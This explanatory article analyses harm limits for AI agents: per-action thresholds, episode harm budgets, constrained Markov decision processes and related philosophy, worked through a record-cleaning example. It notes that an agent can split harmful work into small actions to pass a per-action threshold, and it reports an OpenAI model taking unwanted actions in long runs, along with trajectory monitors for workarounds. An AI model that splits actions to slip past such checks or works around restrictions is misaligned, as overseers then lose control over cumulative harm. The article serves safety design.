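# Limits on cumulative harm by AI agents: per-action thresholds and episode harm budgets

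## What is a harm limit, and over what span of an agent's work can it apply?

A harm limit caps how much harm an AI agent may do while working on a task. Whoever runs the agent picks a measure of harm and a maximum level, then stops or redirects the agent when its next action would push the measured harm above that level. Harm limits differ mainly in how much work they cover, which may be a single action, the whole task, or something in between.

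Much of the formal work on such limits comes from safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that studies how agents can learn by trial and error without doing too much damage along the way. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) sorts the field's definitions of "safe" into four groups: an agent may count as safe because it performs consistently, because it keeps within set constraints, because its objective matches what people want, or because people can intervene. Harm limits are constraints, so an agent can respect one and still pursue the wrong objective or do poor work.

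### Agents, steps and episodes

In reinforcement learning, an agent is anything that chooses actions in an environment, observes the consequences and receives a numerical reward. A typical AI agent for office work is a language model running in a loop. The model reads the task and the results so far and writes a tool call, which is an instruction to other software. That software executes the instruction and returns the result, and the model writes the next call.

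Suppose a company asks such an agent to tidy up its customer database. A step is a single action by the agent, such as a tool call that merges two entries that seem to belong to the same person, together with whatever follows from it before the next action. An episode is the whole run of steps on one assigned task, from start to stop. How much work each unit covers depends on how people set up the task. One step may correct a single phone number, while another runs a script over ten thousand records. If the company splits the same cleaning job into ten separate assignments, there are ten episodes.

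Episodes can now be very long. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can manage using the 50% time horizon, which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest readings in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, passes on the headline figure from the news outlet The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

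The one-week figure is uncertain because, as Faisal notes, the human times in the new set of tasks are mostly estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Agents can also succeed less often on a company's own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports an estimated 35% success rate for its agents in October on in-house research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

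For a harm limit, though, failed episodes matter too, because an agent that gives up after a thousand steps may have hurt someone with any of those steps.

The number of agent steps equivalent to an hour of human work depends on how much each step does. A forty-hour week would come to 1,000 steps if each step did 2.4 minutes of human work, and more if each step did less.

### Putting a number on harm

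Capping harm requires expressing it as a number, because a threshold compares one quantity with another and a budget adds up many quantities, which must share a unit. The harm cost is a non-negative number assigned to a step for the harm it does.

The hard part is deciding what the figure should measure, because a bad outcome that follows an action might have happened anyway. Under the most widely accepted account in philosophy and law, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson turned this account into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. The formula compares the action with a default action that somebody has to choose, such as giving a placebo when the question is whether a drug does harm.

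Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so survival rates don't distinguish them. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without treatment. Measured against no treatment, treatment 2 therefore has an expected harm of 0.1, or one patient in ten, and treatment 1 has none.

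Leaving out the background facts about the patient, which the full version includes, the formula for the harm of an action *a* with outcome *y* is:

h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y)}

Here *ā* is the default action, *y\** is an outcome that the default might have produced, and *U* is how well off the affected person is. The sum runs over the possible values of *y\**, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The "max" sets a term to zero when the person would have been no better off under the default.

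The zero in the harm formula keeps harm separate from benefit. The benefit formula reverses the subtraction, and Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both have a net gain of 0.3, but recording only that figure omits the patients whom treatment 2 killed. A harm limit built on this definition applies only to the harm term, so an agent cannot offset harm to one customer by doing good for another.

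The choice of default can greatly change how much harm is counted. For the agent in the customer database, the obvious default is to leave the records as they are. Under that default, a customer who loses access because of a bad merge counts as harmed by the agent, but one who fails to log in because she had already forgotten her password does not. Another possible default is the work of a careful clerk, in which case the agent's harm includes only the customers who would have kept their access if the clerk had done the job.

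Two difficulties affect any limit that uses such numbers. First, what would have happened otherwise cannot be determined from outcome statistics alone, so the calculation needs a causal model of the situation, and in practice the result will usually be an estimate. Second, Richens and colleagues work through the simplest case, one agent taking one action, though they hold that the definitions extend to sequences. Treating the summed harm of a thousand steps as the harm of the episode is a further assumption, and it can be wrong.

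Cruder measures are common. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a yes-or-no cost signal in six simulated control tasks. In one, a four-legged robot runs along an avenue and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. Such a signal is easy to compute, but it doesn't distinguish a slight excess from a gross one.

An agent can also weigh harm against benefit without any limit on harm. Richens and colleagues multiply harm by a factor they call harm aversion and subtract the result from the agent's utility. At a harm aversion of 1, the agent will accept one unit of expected harm in exchange for two units of expected benefit. Enough benefit can then justify any amount of harm. With a limit, people set the maximum harm in advance, and the agent does as well as it can without exceeding it.

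### A model of acting step by step

The standard mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. It gives a probability for each starting state and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states and a reward for the step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the state has to include everything from the past that still matters.

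In the customer database, the state could be the current contents of the records and the number of steps left, and the reward could be the number of records the agent cleans in a step. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Many versions of the Markov decision process include a discount factor, a number below one that scales down the reward or cost of each later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a record cleaned a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 times as much as one cleaned now. A constrained Markov decision process adds harm costs to the model and requires the agent to keep their total under a cap while maximising reward.

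### Four kinds of limit

The four kinds of limit differ in which harm they count together.

- A per-action threshold allows any single action whose harm cost is below a fixed level, whatever came before.
- An episode budget is a cap on the sum of harm costs over one episode. At any moment the remaining budget is the cap minus the harm costs charged so far.
- A rolling limit is a cap on harm within any recent stretch of steps, such as the last hundred, or on a running total that fades with time.
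- Aggregate accounting judges total harm from the overall outcome, and this total need not equal the sum of separately measured steps. If two steps each lock the same customer out for the same hour, a step-by-step sum may charge for two hours where the customer lost one.

In reinforcement learning, a per-action threshold is a form of what Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call an instantaneous constraint, which must hold at every time step. An episode budget is a form of what they call a cumulative constraint. Their example is an electric car on its way to a charging station, where the energy used over the whole trip must stay below what the battery holds. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between "episodic" constraints, which they associate with quantities such as total energy consumption, and "instantaneous" constraints, which they associate with avoiding accidents and damage.

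Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez distinguish cumulative constraints that cap the expected total from those that cap the probability that the total passes some level. If the cap is on the expected total, a single episode may exceed it as long as the average does not.

### The record-cleaning example

We can compare the four limits using one numerical example. An agent has 1,000 steps to clean a company's customer records. At each step, it can use a fast method, use a slow method, or idle.

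| Action | Records cleaned per step | Harm points per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast method | 9 | 0.8 |
| Slow method | 2 | 0.1 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 |

The per-action threshold is 1 harm point and the episode budget is 200.

A harm point could stand for one customer locked out of an account for one hour who would otherwise have had access. The fast method might merge any two entries with the same name and postcode. Sometimes the entries belong to two different people, and one of them cannot log in until the company separates the records. The slow method might also compare payment histories, which takes longer but catches most of these cases. Customers would then lose an average of 48 minutes of access per fast step and 6 minutes per slow step. The threshold would be one lost customer-hour in a single step, and the budget would be 200 lost customer-hours over the whole job.

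The slow method does less harm per record as well as per step. It does 0.05 points of harm for each record it cleans, compared with about 0.09 for the fast method. But the fast method cleans seven more records per step, which matters if the database is large, because the agent has only 1,000 steps. Both methods do less than 1 point of harm per step, so the per-action threshold permits either one at every step. Whether the agent stays within the episode budget depends on how many steps it takes with each method.

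The basic example uses fixed harm points, known as soon as the step ends, and adds them up without discounting. A real company would find all of this harder, starting with the choice of unit. Lockouts are brief and the company can reverse them. If the same points must also cover a leaked home address or a deleted order history, somebody has to decide how many hours of lockout are as harmful as a leaked address, because no formula for the limit will provide that number.

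## How can every action pass its threshold while the total harm is large?

Because a per-action threshold takes no account of earlier steps, an action that costs 0.8 harm points passes a threshold of 1 at the thousandth step just as it did at the first. Write θ for the threshold and c₁, c₂, …, cₙ for the harm costs of n permitted steps. Each cost is below θ, so

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ < nθ

A per-action threshold θ guarantees only that the total harm from n actions cannot exceed nθ. An agent can get arbitrarily close to that total by keeping every action just below θ, and the rule does not limit n.

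In the record-cleaning example, θ is 1 and n is 1,000, so the company knows only that the total harm will stay below 1,000 points. The agent earns its reward by cleaning records, so it uses the fast method at every step. It passes every check, cleans 9,000 records and does 800 points of harm, reaching the budget figure of 200 points at step 250. An agent with no limit would have done the same, because the fast method never exceeds the threshold.

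The bound also grows with the length of the job. If the company gives the agent a job twice as long, in steps of the same size, nθ doubles even though the threshold θ stays the same.

### The verdict depends on how the work is cut

Suppose the agent writes a script that runs the fast method twice in one tool call. The call does 1.6 points of harm, so the threshold blocks it. If the agent runs the method in two separate calls instead, both pass, even though they merge the same entries and lock out the same customers. In general, a threshold θ blocks any action whose harm H is θ or more, but it allows the same work split into k equal pieces if k is greater than H/θ. With a threshold of 1, an action that does 50 points of harm passes if it is split into 51 equal pieces.

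The rule can also block the gentler method while allowing the rougher one. A script that runs the slow method eleven times cleans 22 records and does 1.1 points of harm, so the threshold blocks it. The fast method does nearly twice as much harm per record, but it passes because each call does only 0.8 points. Adding up the harm avoids this problem, because the total stays at 800 points however anyone divides the work.

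The division into small actions is often unintentional. One tool edits a single record and another takes a list because whoever wrote them was thinking about convenience. Training can then favour small calls, since only calls that pass earn reward. An episode budget has a similar weakness. If the company splits the cleaning job into ten assignments and gives each one 200 points, it has allowed 2,000 points of harm in total.

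Steps that look harmless can also combine to cause harm, even when there are no small harms to add up. *SafetyDrift* (2026) defines the general case as a run that violates a safety property even though each action counts as safe given its immediate context. In its example, an agent reads an internal document that contains credentials and then sends an email. Either action is fine alone, but the sequence leaks the credentials. *AgentAuditor* (2025), a study of automated safety evaluators for agents, lists the accumulation of harmless operations as one reason these evaluators do worse than human annotators.

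The leak and the 800 points of harm in the record-cleaning example need different fixes. If each step of the leak is scored separately as zero harm, the total is zero, and an episode budget would miss it. If the email is instead scored in light of what the agent has already read, even a per-action threshold would stop it. In the record-cleaning example, every harm score was already correct, so better scoring would change nothing.

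### Tightening the threshold

The obvious repair is a lower threshold. To guarantee that n steps stay within a budget B, the company can set θ to B/n, which comes to 200/1,000, or 0.2 points. The fast method then fails the check and the agent falls back on the slow one. Since an action must cost less than the threshold to pass, every possible setting leads to one of three results:

| Threshold | Methods the agent may use | Records cleaned | Total harm |
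| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 or lower | None (idle) | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.8 | Slow | 2,000 | 100 |
| Above 0.8 | Fast and slow | 9,000 | 800 |

A threshold of 0.2 keeps the total under 200 points, but the agent cleans only 2,000 records and uses only half of the harm the company was willing to accept. No threshold gives a result between 2,000 and 9,000 records, because a threshold either always permits a method or never does. An episode budget does better because it lets the agent take some fast steps.

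Setting a tighter threshold also requires knowing the number of steps, n, in advance. If the job turns out to need 2,000 steps and the budget stays at 200, the threshold has to drop to 0.1, which rules out the slow method as well, so the agent can't do any cleaning. A low threshold also blocks the occasional step whose benefit justifies its harm. If a repair to the database index would do 0.5 points of harm but help with every later step, a threshold of 0.2 forbids it, even if the agent would otherwise finish the job with 100 points of the budget unused.

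### The same arithmetic for risk

So far each step has done a known amount of harm. Many actions instead carry a small chance of something serious, and the company might permit any action for which that chance is below a fixed level. If each step has a chance ε of causing the harm, and the steps are independent, then all n steps go well with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harm is therefore

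1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step has an independent 5% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm passes 50% at step 14. With a 1% chance per step, it passes 50% at step 69. With a 0.1% chance, it reaches 63% after 1,000 steps. To keep the chance of harm in a 1,000-step episode to 5%, each step's chance would have to be about one in 19,500, and confirming a rate that low would require observing tens of thousands of steps.

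Evidence on how agents fail at tasks suggests that the independence assumption is often wrong. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on subtasks that involve calls to other software, first singly and then in chains of up to 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks on average. If its failures were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which doesn't recheck every intermediate result in a chain, but according to the benchmark's analysis, the agents also have some real ability to carry on through a long task.

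The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a continuous version of the formula in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long a person would need. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Ord now thinks the failure rate declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes this newer view and argues that curves of success against task length can't establish it either. If some tasks are hard and others easy, agents fail the hard ones early, so the overall failure rate falls even when the rate within each task is constant. Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations.

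Errors can also persist and make later steps worse. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. The tracing was done by a language model. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents catch their errors and recover. Still, the findings give a reason to expect bad steps to come in clusters.

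Dependence between steps matters less for a harm limit than for the chance of at least one harm. If each of n steps has a probability ε of harm, the expected number of harms is nε, however the steps depend on each other. At 5% per step, a 1,000-step episode contains 50 harmful steps on average. The chance of at least one harm does vary with dependence, from ε when all the steps go wrong together or not at all, to nε (or certainty, if nε exceeds 1) when harms coincide in the same episode as little as possible. If clustering leaves more episodes free of harm, the others must contain more harm on average.

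### Two permitted acts that are jointly forbidden

Moral philosophers know this problem from a debate about absolute prohibitions. An absolutist holds that certain kinds of act, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they would do. Almost any act has some tiny chance of being one of these, so absolutists need a policy on risk. One option is to apply the prohibition only if the chance is above some threshold t.

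Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued against this option with a case about two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a bystander can save each group only by shooting that skier. The bystander's moral theory requires shooting a skier who means to kill and forbids shooting one who is merely oblivious. Suppose the threshold t is 10% and each skier independently has a 9% chance of being oblivious. Each shot is below the threshold, so the bystander ought to take it. But the chance that at least one skier is oblivious is 1 − (0.91)², or about 17%, so the theory forbids shooting both.

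Suppose the bystander is a good enough marksman to kill both with one bullet. The threshold forbids that shot because it is a single act with a 17% risk, but it permits two shots with the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls it implausible that the number of bullets should matter. The script that runs the fast method twice raises the same difficulty about the number of tool calls.

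*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) identifies the principle that such thresholds violate. If it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude acts that interact. For example, if cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off, it is not right to cut one regardless of whether one cuts the other. The leaked credentials interact as the wires do. The fast steps are like the skiers, since no fast step makes any other more harmful, so the principle applies to them.

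Measuring risk differently doesn't avoid the problem. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach considers every rule that judges an act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, and forbids it when the probability of wrongdoing, the expected amount or some other statistic passes a fixed limit. The paper proves that no such rule can at once permit some risks, forbid others, give a verdict on every act, and give the same verdict on morally equivalent acts. Enough permitted acts will together amount to a forbidden one. A defender can reply that there is one correct way to divide up acts, but it would be hard to argue that the correct way is to count each tool call as one act.

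### Do the philosophers' replies help an agent?

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each person separately, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Each skier has only a 9% chance of being wrongly killed, so on their view the bystander may shoot both, whether with one bullet or two.

For the record-cleaning agent, this would mean a cap on the harm to each customer. If the agent locks out 800 different customers for an hour each, a cap of two hours per customer never takes effect. The cap would still help by stopping the agent from locking out the same customer fifty times. But the check would need a memory, because the agent's software would have to track the harm each customer has already suffered.

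Huemer adds that individual caps can favour the worse option when chance selects the victims. With a cap of 10%, a soldier may not shoot one person who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but may let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, because each of the million people in each city faces only a 10% risk.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends judging each choice by itself, on the grounds that absolute duties apply to the choice at hand. One shouldn't lie now, for example, even to avoid telling five lies later. On this view a person might permissibly take 1,000 separate 1% risks of killing an innocent person, each to save ten people, although the chance of killing at least one innocent person is about 0.99996. Tarsney concedes the awkward result that shooting is wrong if the bystander can only shoot both skiers with one bullet or spare both,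 but becomes permissible if the bystander can also shoot them separately. This reply may work as a defence of absolutism, but it doesn't solve the company's problem, because the company cares how many customers lose access.

The reply closest to an episode budget applies the threshold to whole sequences of acts. On this view, once the bystander has shot one skier, shooting the other becomes wrong. Huemer rejects this because it would forbid nearly any criminal justice in a large society. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, they would almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials. The rule would also make the standard of proof depend on a jury's history. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next trial, while a new jury would need 95%. Tarsney likewise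 finds it implausible that one person may take a risk and another may not, merely because the other has used more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

These objections are much weaker against a company's harm budget. The court system runs into trouble because its cap stays fixed while the number of trials grows, but a company can allow 200 points for 1,000 steps and more for a larger job. An episode also has a definite start and end, unlike a lifetime of moral choices. What an agent may do still depends on history, since two agents may face identical records and only the one with budget left is allowed to use the fast method. That dependence is less strange when dividing an agreed amount of harm over a job than when deciding what a court owes a defendant.

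Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute prohibitions and weigh every risk in proportion to its probability. If a wrong that is certain to happen has weight W, a chance p of it has weight p × W. An agent can apply this rule one step at a time without remembering earlier steps, and small risks always count. But the rule sets no ceiling on total harm, and neither does the harm aversion of Richens and colleagues. The next section shows how a budget can determine the weight.

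Risk analysts have a similar dispute about the de minimis principle, which allows people to ignore sufficiently small risks. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, object that it either ignores what nobody should ignore, such as the sure death of a person, or is unusable for people with limited information. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022) they trace the trouble to a choice between applying the cutoff locally and applying it globally. Aven and Seif defend the principle as useful in practice. An AI agent is better placed than a person to apply a cutoff to its risks as a whole, because software can log every past step. It still doesn't know what its later steps will cost. (Whether very small harms belong in the total at all is a separate question, which comes up with aggregate accounting.)

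### What per-action thresholds do well

Much of the case for per-action thresholds is that they need no memory of earlier actions, but this also lets harm build up. The check needs only the proposed action and an estimate of its harm, so software can run it before the action takes effect. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,139 agent runs, criticises step-by-step evaluation for missing accumulated risk, but it also points out that evaluations of whole runs typically give their verdict after the run has ended, which is too late to block any of its actions. For each run, the benchmark marks the turn where the first sign of risk appears and the turn after which continuing would cause irreversible harm, so researchers can test whether a monitor steps in between them.

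A threshold also still works after the software loses state. Suppose the software crashes at step 600 and restarts from a copy it saved at step 400. If the running total was part of that copy, it will be missing 200 steps of harm. With the fast method that is 160 points, so the agent has far more budget left than it should. Wang and colleagues note that a restored agent can also repeat actions it has already completed, including payments.

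A threshold also stops a single disastrous act that a budget would allow. The budget is 200 points at the start of the episode, so it would allow an action that causes 150 points of harm. A threshold of 1 point blocks that action if its estimated harm is roughly right and the agent can't split the action into smaller ones. This protection may matter more than controlling the total when one mistake could be irreversible, such as deleting every customer's order history.

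In a short job, a per-action threshold can be enough to keep total harm within the budget. With a threshold of 1 and a budget of 200, no job of 200 steps or fewer can exceed the budget. A longer job can exceed it even if every action passes the threshold.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a similar change in practice. Many safety controls for AI assistants block a forbidden action or ask the user to approve a sensitive one. OpenAI writes that for models that work alone for hours, days or weeks, "monitoring individual actions no longer suffices to track the intent of the overall trajectory". The company came to this view after a model built for long-running tasks took unwanted actions during limited internal use, and it paused access to the model.

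OpenAI then added a monitor that reviews the whole run so far and can pause the session until the user decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The post gives no detection rates, and the model may not have tried the same actions again.

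OpenAI's monitor checks for signs that a model is working around a restriction. It might find nothing wrong with the record-cleaning agent, which uses a permitted method a thousand times on the task it was given. Detecting the problem requires adding up the harm from all of the agent's actions.

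## How does a constrained Markov decision process cap total harm?

Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard reference on this model. Much of the later work on safe reinforcement learning starts from the problem it describes, which is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping total harm under a cap.

### The problem in symbols

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways to write a safety constraint. One of the most popular is a cap on the expected total. The task is to choose a policy that maximises

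E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here t numbers the steps from 0, and both sums run over the whole episode. The agent's action at step t earns the reward rₜ and has the harm cost cₜ, both of which can depend on the current state. The discount factor is γ, and γ = 1 means no discounting. The cap d is the episode budget. E is the expected value, which averages over the possible starting states, the possible results of the agent's actions, and any random choices the policy makes.

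The record-cleaning example has no discounting, and each method gives the same result at every step, so only the number of steps with each method matters. If f is the number of fast steps and s the number of slow ones, the problem is to

maximise 9f + 2s subject to 0.8f + 0.1s ≤ 200 and f + s ≤ 1,000

If every step is slow, the agent cleans 2,000 records and does 100 points of harm, which leaves 100 points of the budget. Changing one step from slow to fast adds 7 records and 0.7 points. The remaining 100 points allow 100/0.7 changes, or about 142.9, which add 1,000 records. At the optimum, one seventh of the steps are fast and the agent cleans 3,000 records. If only whole steps can be changed, the agent takes 142 fast steps and 858 slow ones, cleans 2,994 records and does 199.4 points of harm. Changing one more step to fast would bring the total to 200.1, which is over the budget.

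An agent can make up the missing 6 records, on average, by randomising one step. It takes 142 fast steps, then uses the fast method on one more step with probability 6/7, which brings its expected harm to exactly 200 points. Constrained Markov decision processes may need a little randomness of this kind. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies in which the number of constraints limits how much randomisation any run requires.

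In a real database, an action's results depend on which records the agent is looking at. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, explain how to solve the problem in that case. The unknowns are the probabilities that the agent is in a given state and takes a given action at a given step. Expected reward and expected harm are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so the problem is a linear programme, a standard type that software solves reliably. However, the programme can become too large to solve easily, since 1,000 steps, three actions and only a million possible states give three billion unknowns. Large applications therefore mostly use approximate methods, many of which replace the cap with a penalty on harm.

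### The harm price

The Lagrangian is a formula that replaces the cap with a charge of λ units of reward for each harm point. Leaving out the discount factor, it is

L = E[Σ rₜ] − λ × (E[Σ cₜ] − d)

For a fixed λ, finding the policy with the highest L is an ordinary Markov decision process in which each step has the reward rₜ − λcₜ. In the record-cleaning example, a fast step is then worth 9 − 0.8λ, a slow step 2 − 0.1λ, and an idle step nothing. The best method depends on λ:

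| λ (records per harm point) | Best method | Total harm | Highest value of L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10 | Fast | 800 | 9,000 − 600λ |
| Between 10 and 20 | Slow | 100 | 2,000 + 100λ |
| Above 20 | Idle | 0 | 200λ |

The correct λ minimizes the highest value of L. In the table this happens at λ = 10, where that value is 3,000. The best policy under the cap also cleans 3,000 records, and the two numbers match because of a property called strong duality. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, assume that at least one policy stays strictly below the cap, as idling does here. This assumption is standard in the field.

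The λ that solves the problem is the reward given up per harm point avoided at the optimum. It is also the reward gained per point when the budget is raised slightly. Raising the budget from 200 to 201 points, for example, would let the agent clean 10 more records, for a total of 3,010. For budgets between 0 and 100 points, λ is 20 records per point, because extra budget lets the agent replace idle steps with slow ones. Between 100 and 800 points, it is 10. Above 800, it is zero, because the agent already uses the fast method at every step.

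Huemer's weights for risk and the harm aversion of Richens and colleagues both require someone to choose how much a unit of harm matters. With a budget, people choose the total harm allowed, and the weight, or harm price, follows from that total and the details of the job. This matters when the job changes. If the fast method cleaned 12 records a step instead of 9, an agent with a fixed harm price of 10 would use it at every step and do 800 points of harm. Under a budget of 200, the harm price would rise to about 14.3 and the total would stay at 200.

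Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) compare fixed weights with explicit limits for agents that must stay within a safe region, in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*. They prove that both methods allow the same trade-offs between safety and reward. But they point out that the weight needed for a given level of safety is hard to work out, and that if the weight is too large, an agent may be safe only because it never does its task. In the record-cleaning example, that happens at any weight above 20.

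A fixed penalty per point of harm also can't by itself make the agent stop at 200 points. At exactly 10 records a point, fast and slow steps are both worth 1, so an agent that knows only the penalty has no reason to take 142 fast steps rather than none or a thousand. It would use only the fast method at 9.99 and only the slow one at 10.01.

### Why the best policy spends the whole budget

At the solution, the policy makes L as large as possible for the given λ, and λ makes L as small as possible for the given policy. Suppose the policy's expected harm were below d. The bracket in the formula would then be negative, and lowering λ would lower L, so λ would have to be zero. It follows that

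λ × (d − E[Σ cₜ]) = 0

Either the penalty per unit of harm is zero and the cap has no effect on the agent, or the best policy uses the whole harm budget. Mathematicians call this condition complementary slackness.

A binding budget therefore also permits harm up to its limit. The company may have meant 200 lost customer-hours as the worst it would tolerate, but a well-trained agent will aim for that figure. Compared with using only the slow method, the agent locks customers out for another 100 hours to clean another 1,000 records. It is optimizing its objective correctly, since nothing in that objective makes 100 points of harm better than 200.

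The company can use the harm price to check whether its budget is sensible. At 200 points, the last customer-hour of lockout gains 10 clean records. If the company thinks 10 records aren't worth a customer-hour of lockout, the budget is too large. The company can also keep the cap and penalize harm within it. With a penalty of 15 records a point, the agent would use only the slow method and stop at 100 points, and the cap would still limit harm if the job turned out differently. A penalty of 5 would change nothing, because the agent would still gain from every point of harm the budget allows.

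### Discounting makes the cap too loose

A discount factor below one keeps the sums finite even if an episode never ends, but it causes trouble for a harm limit. With γ = 0.99, an agent that uses the fast method at every step has a discounted harm of

0.8 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) ≈ 0.8/0.01 = 80 points

Its real harm over 1,000 steps is 800 points, but its discounted total would stay below a cap of 200 even if the episode never ended. Discounting also means that late accidents hardly count. An action that does 150 points of harm at step 500 adds about 1 point to the discounted total.

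The company could try a lower cap. Its 200 points, spread evenly over 1,000 steps, have a discounted value of 20. But a discounted cap of 20 is compatible with very different amounts of real harm, depending on when the fast steps come:

- If the agent takes 15 fast steps at the start and slow ones after that, it does about 110 points of real harm.
- If it takes 194 slow steps first and then 806 fast ones, it does about 664 points.

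If the company discounts the reward at the same rate, the two schedules are almost equally good. If it counts every cleaned record in full and discounts only the harm, the agent will choose the second. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* analyses problems in which the objective and the constraints have different discount factors. It proves that, if any policy satisfies the constraints, there is an optimal policy that follows a fixed, deterministic rule from some step onward. In the second schedule, that rule is to use the fast method.

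Discounting makes sense for a job that may stop at any moment. Paternain and colleagues explain that a discounted sum is equivalent to an undiscounted sum over an episode of random length. If a job has a 1% chance of ending after each step, it reaches step t with probability 0.99ᵗ, so harm discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step equals the agent's expected total harm before the job ends. Such a job lasts 100 steps on average, but the record-cleaning job always lasts 1,000, so its budget needs a discount factor of 1.

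### An average can hide a disaster

The cap applies to the expected total, so a policy can satisfy it despite a small chance of very large harm. Suppose the agent uses only the slow method but has a 1% chance of deleting the table of login details during the episode, which would do 10,000 points of harm. This risk adds 100 points to the expected harm, bringing it to 200, which is still within the cap. But in one episode in a hundred, the agent does 10,100 points of harm, about fifty times the budget.

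A cap on expected harm also limits how often single episodes can go far over budget. Because harm is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the chance of an episode causing at least k times the budget in harm is at most 1/k. With a budget of 200 points, the chance of an episode reaching 2,000 points is at most one in ten, and the chance of it reaching 20,000 is at most one in a hundred.

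The guarantee is more useful when harm is scored as 1 for a step that goes wrong and 0 otherwise. Wachi and colleagues note that the chance of at least one bad step can't exceed the expected number of bad steps. So if the company wants at most a 5% chance of any data leak in an episode, it can cap the expected number of leaks at 0.05. This cap can be stricter than necessary. If leaks come in clusters of ten, for example, it keeps the chance of any leak to 0.5%.

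Expected totals also don't distinguish a steady policy from a gamble. Suppose the agent chooses randomly at the start of each episode, using the fast method throughout with probability 1/7 and the slow one otherwise. Its expected harm is (800 + 6 × 100)/7, or 200 points, and it cleans an expected 3,000 records. Under the constrained Markov decision process, this policy is as good as one that spreads the fast steps evenly, although one episode in seven causes four times the harm the budget allows. Excluding such policies requires a cap that every episode must satisfy or a measure of the worst episodes. The next section covers both.

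### A good plan can look wrong halfway through

Averaging also causes a problem for planning. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an optimal policy obeys Bellman's principle: whatever state the agent reaches, the rest of the policy is still the best way to continue from there. An algorithm can therefore start at the last step and work backwards. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that the only optimal policy for a constrained process can break this principle. Its example is a multichain process, in which the agent can end up in separate groups of states and cannot move between them.

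A variant of the record-cleaning job shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent is equally likely to receive database A, where the fast method cleans 9 records a step, or database B, where messier entries limit it to 3. Everything else stays the same, and the cap of 200 applies to the average over both databases. For each extra point of harm, the agent can clean 10 more records in database A but only about 1.4 more in database B. The best plan is to use only the slow method in database B, which does 100 points of harm, and to allow 300 points in database A. This averages 200 points of harm and 3,000 cleaned records.

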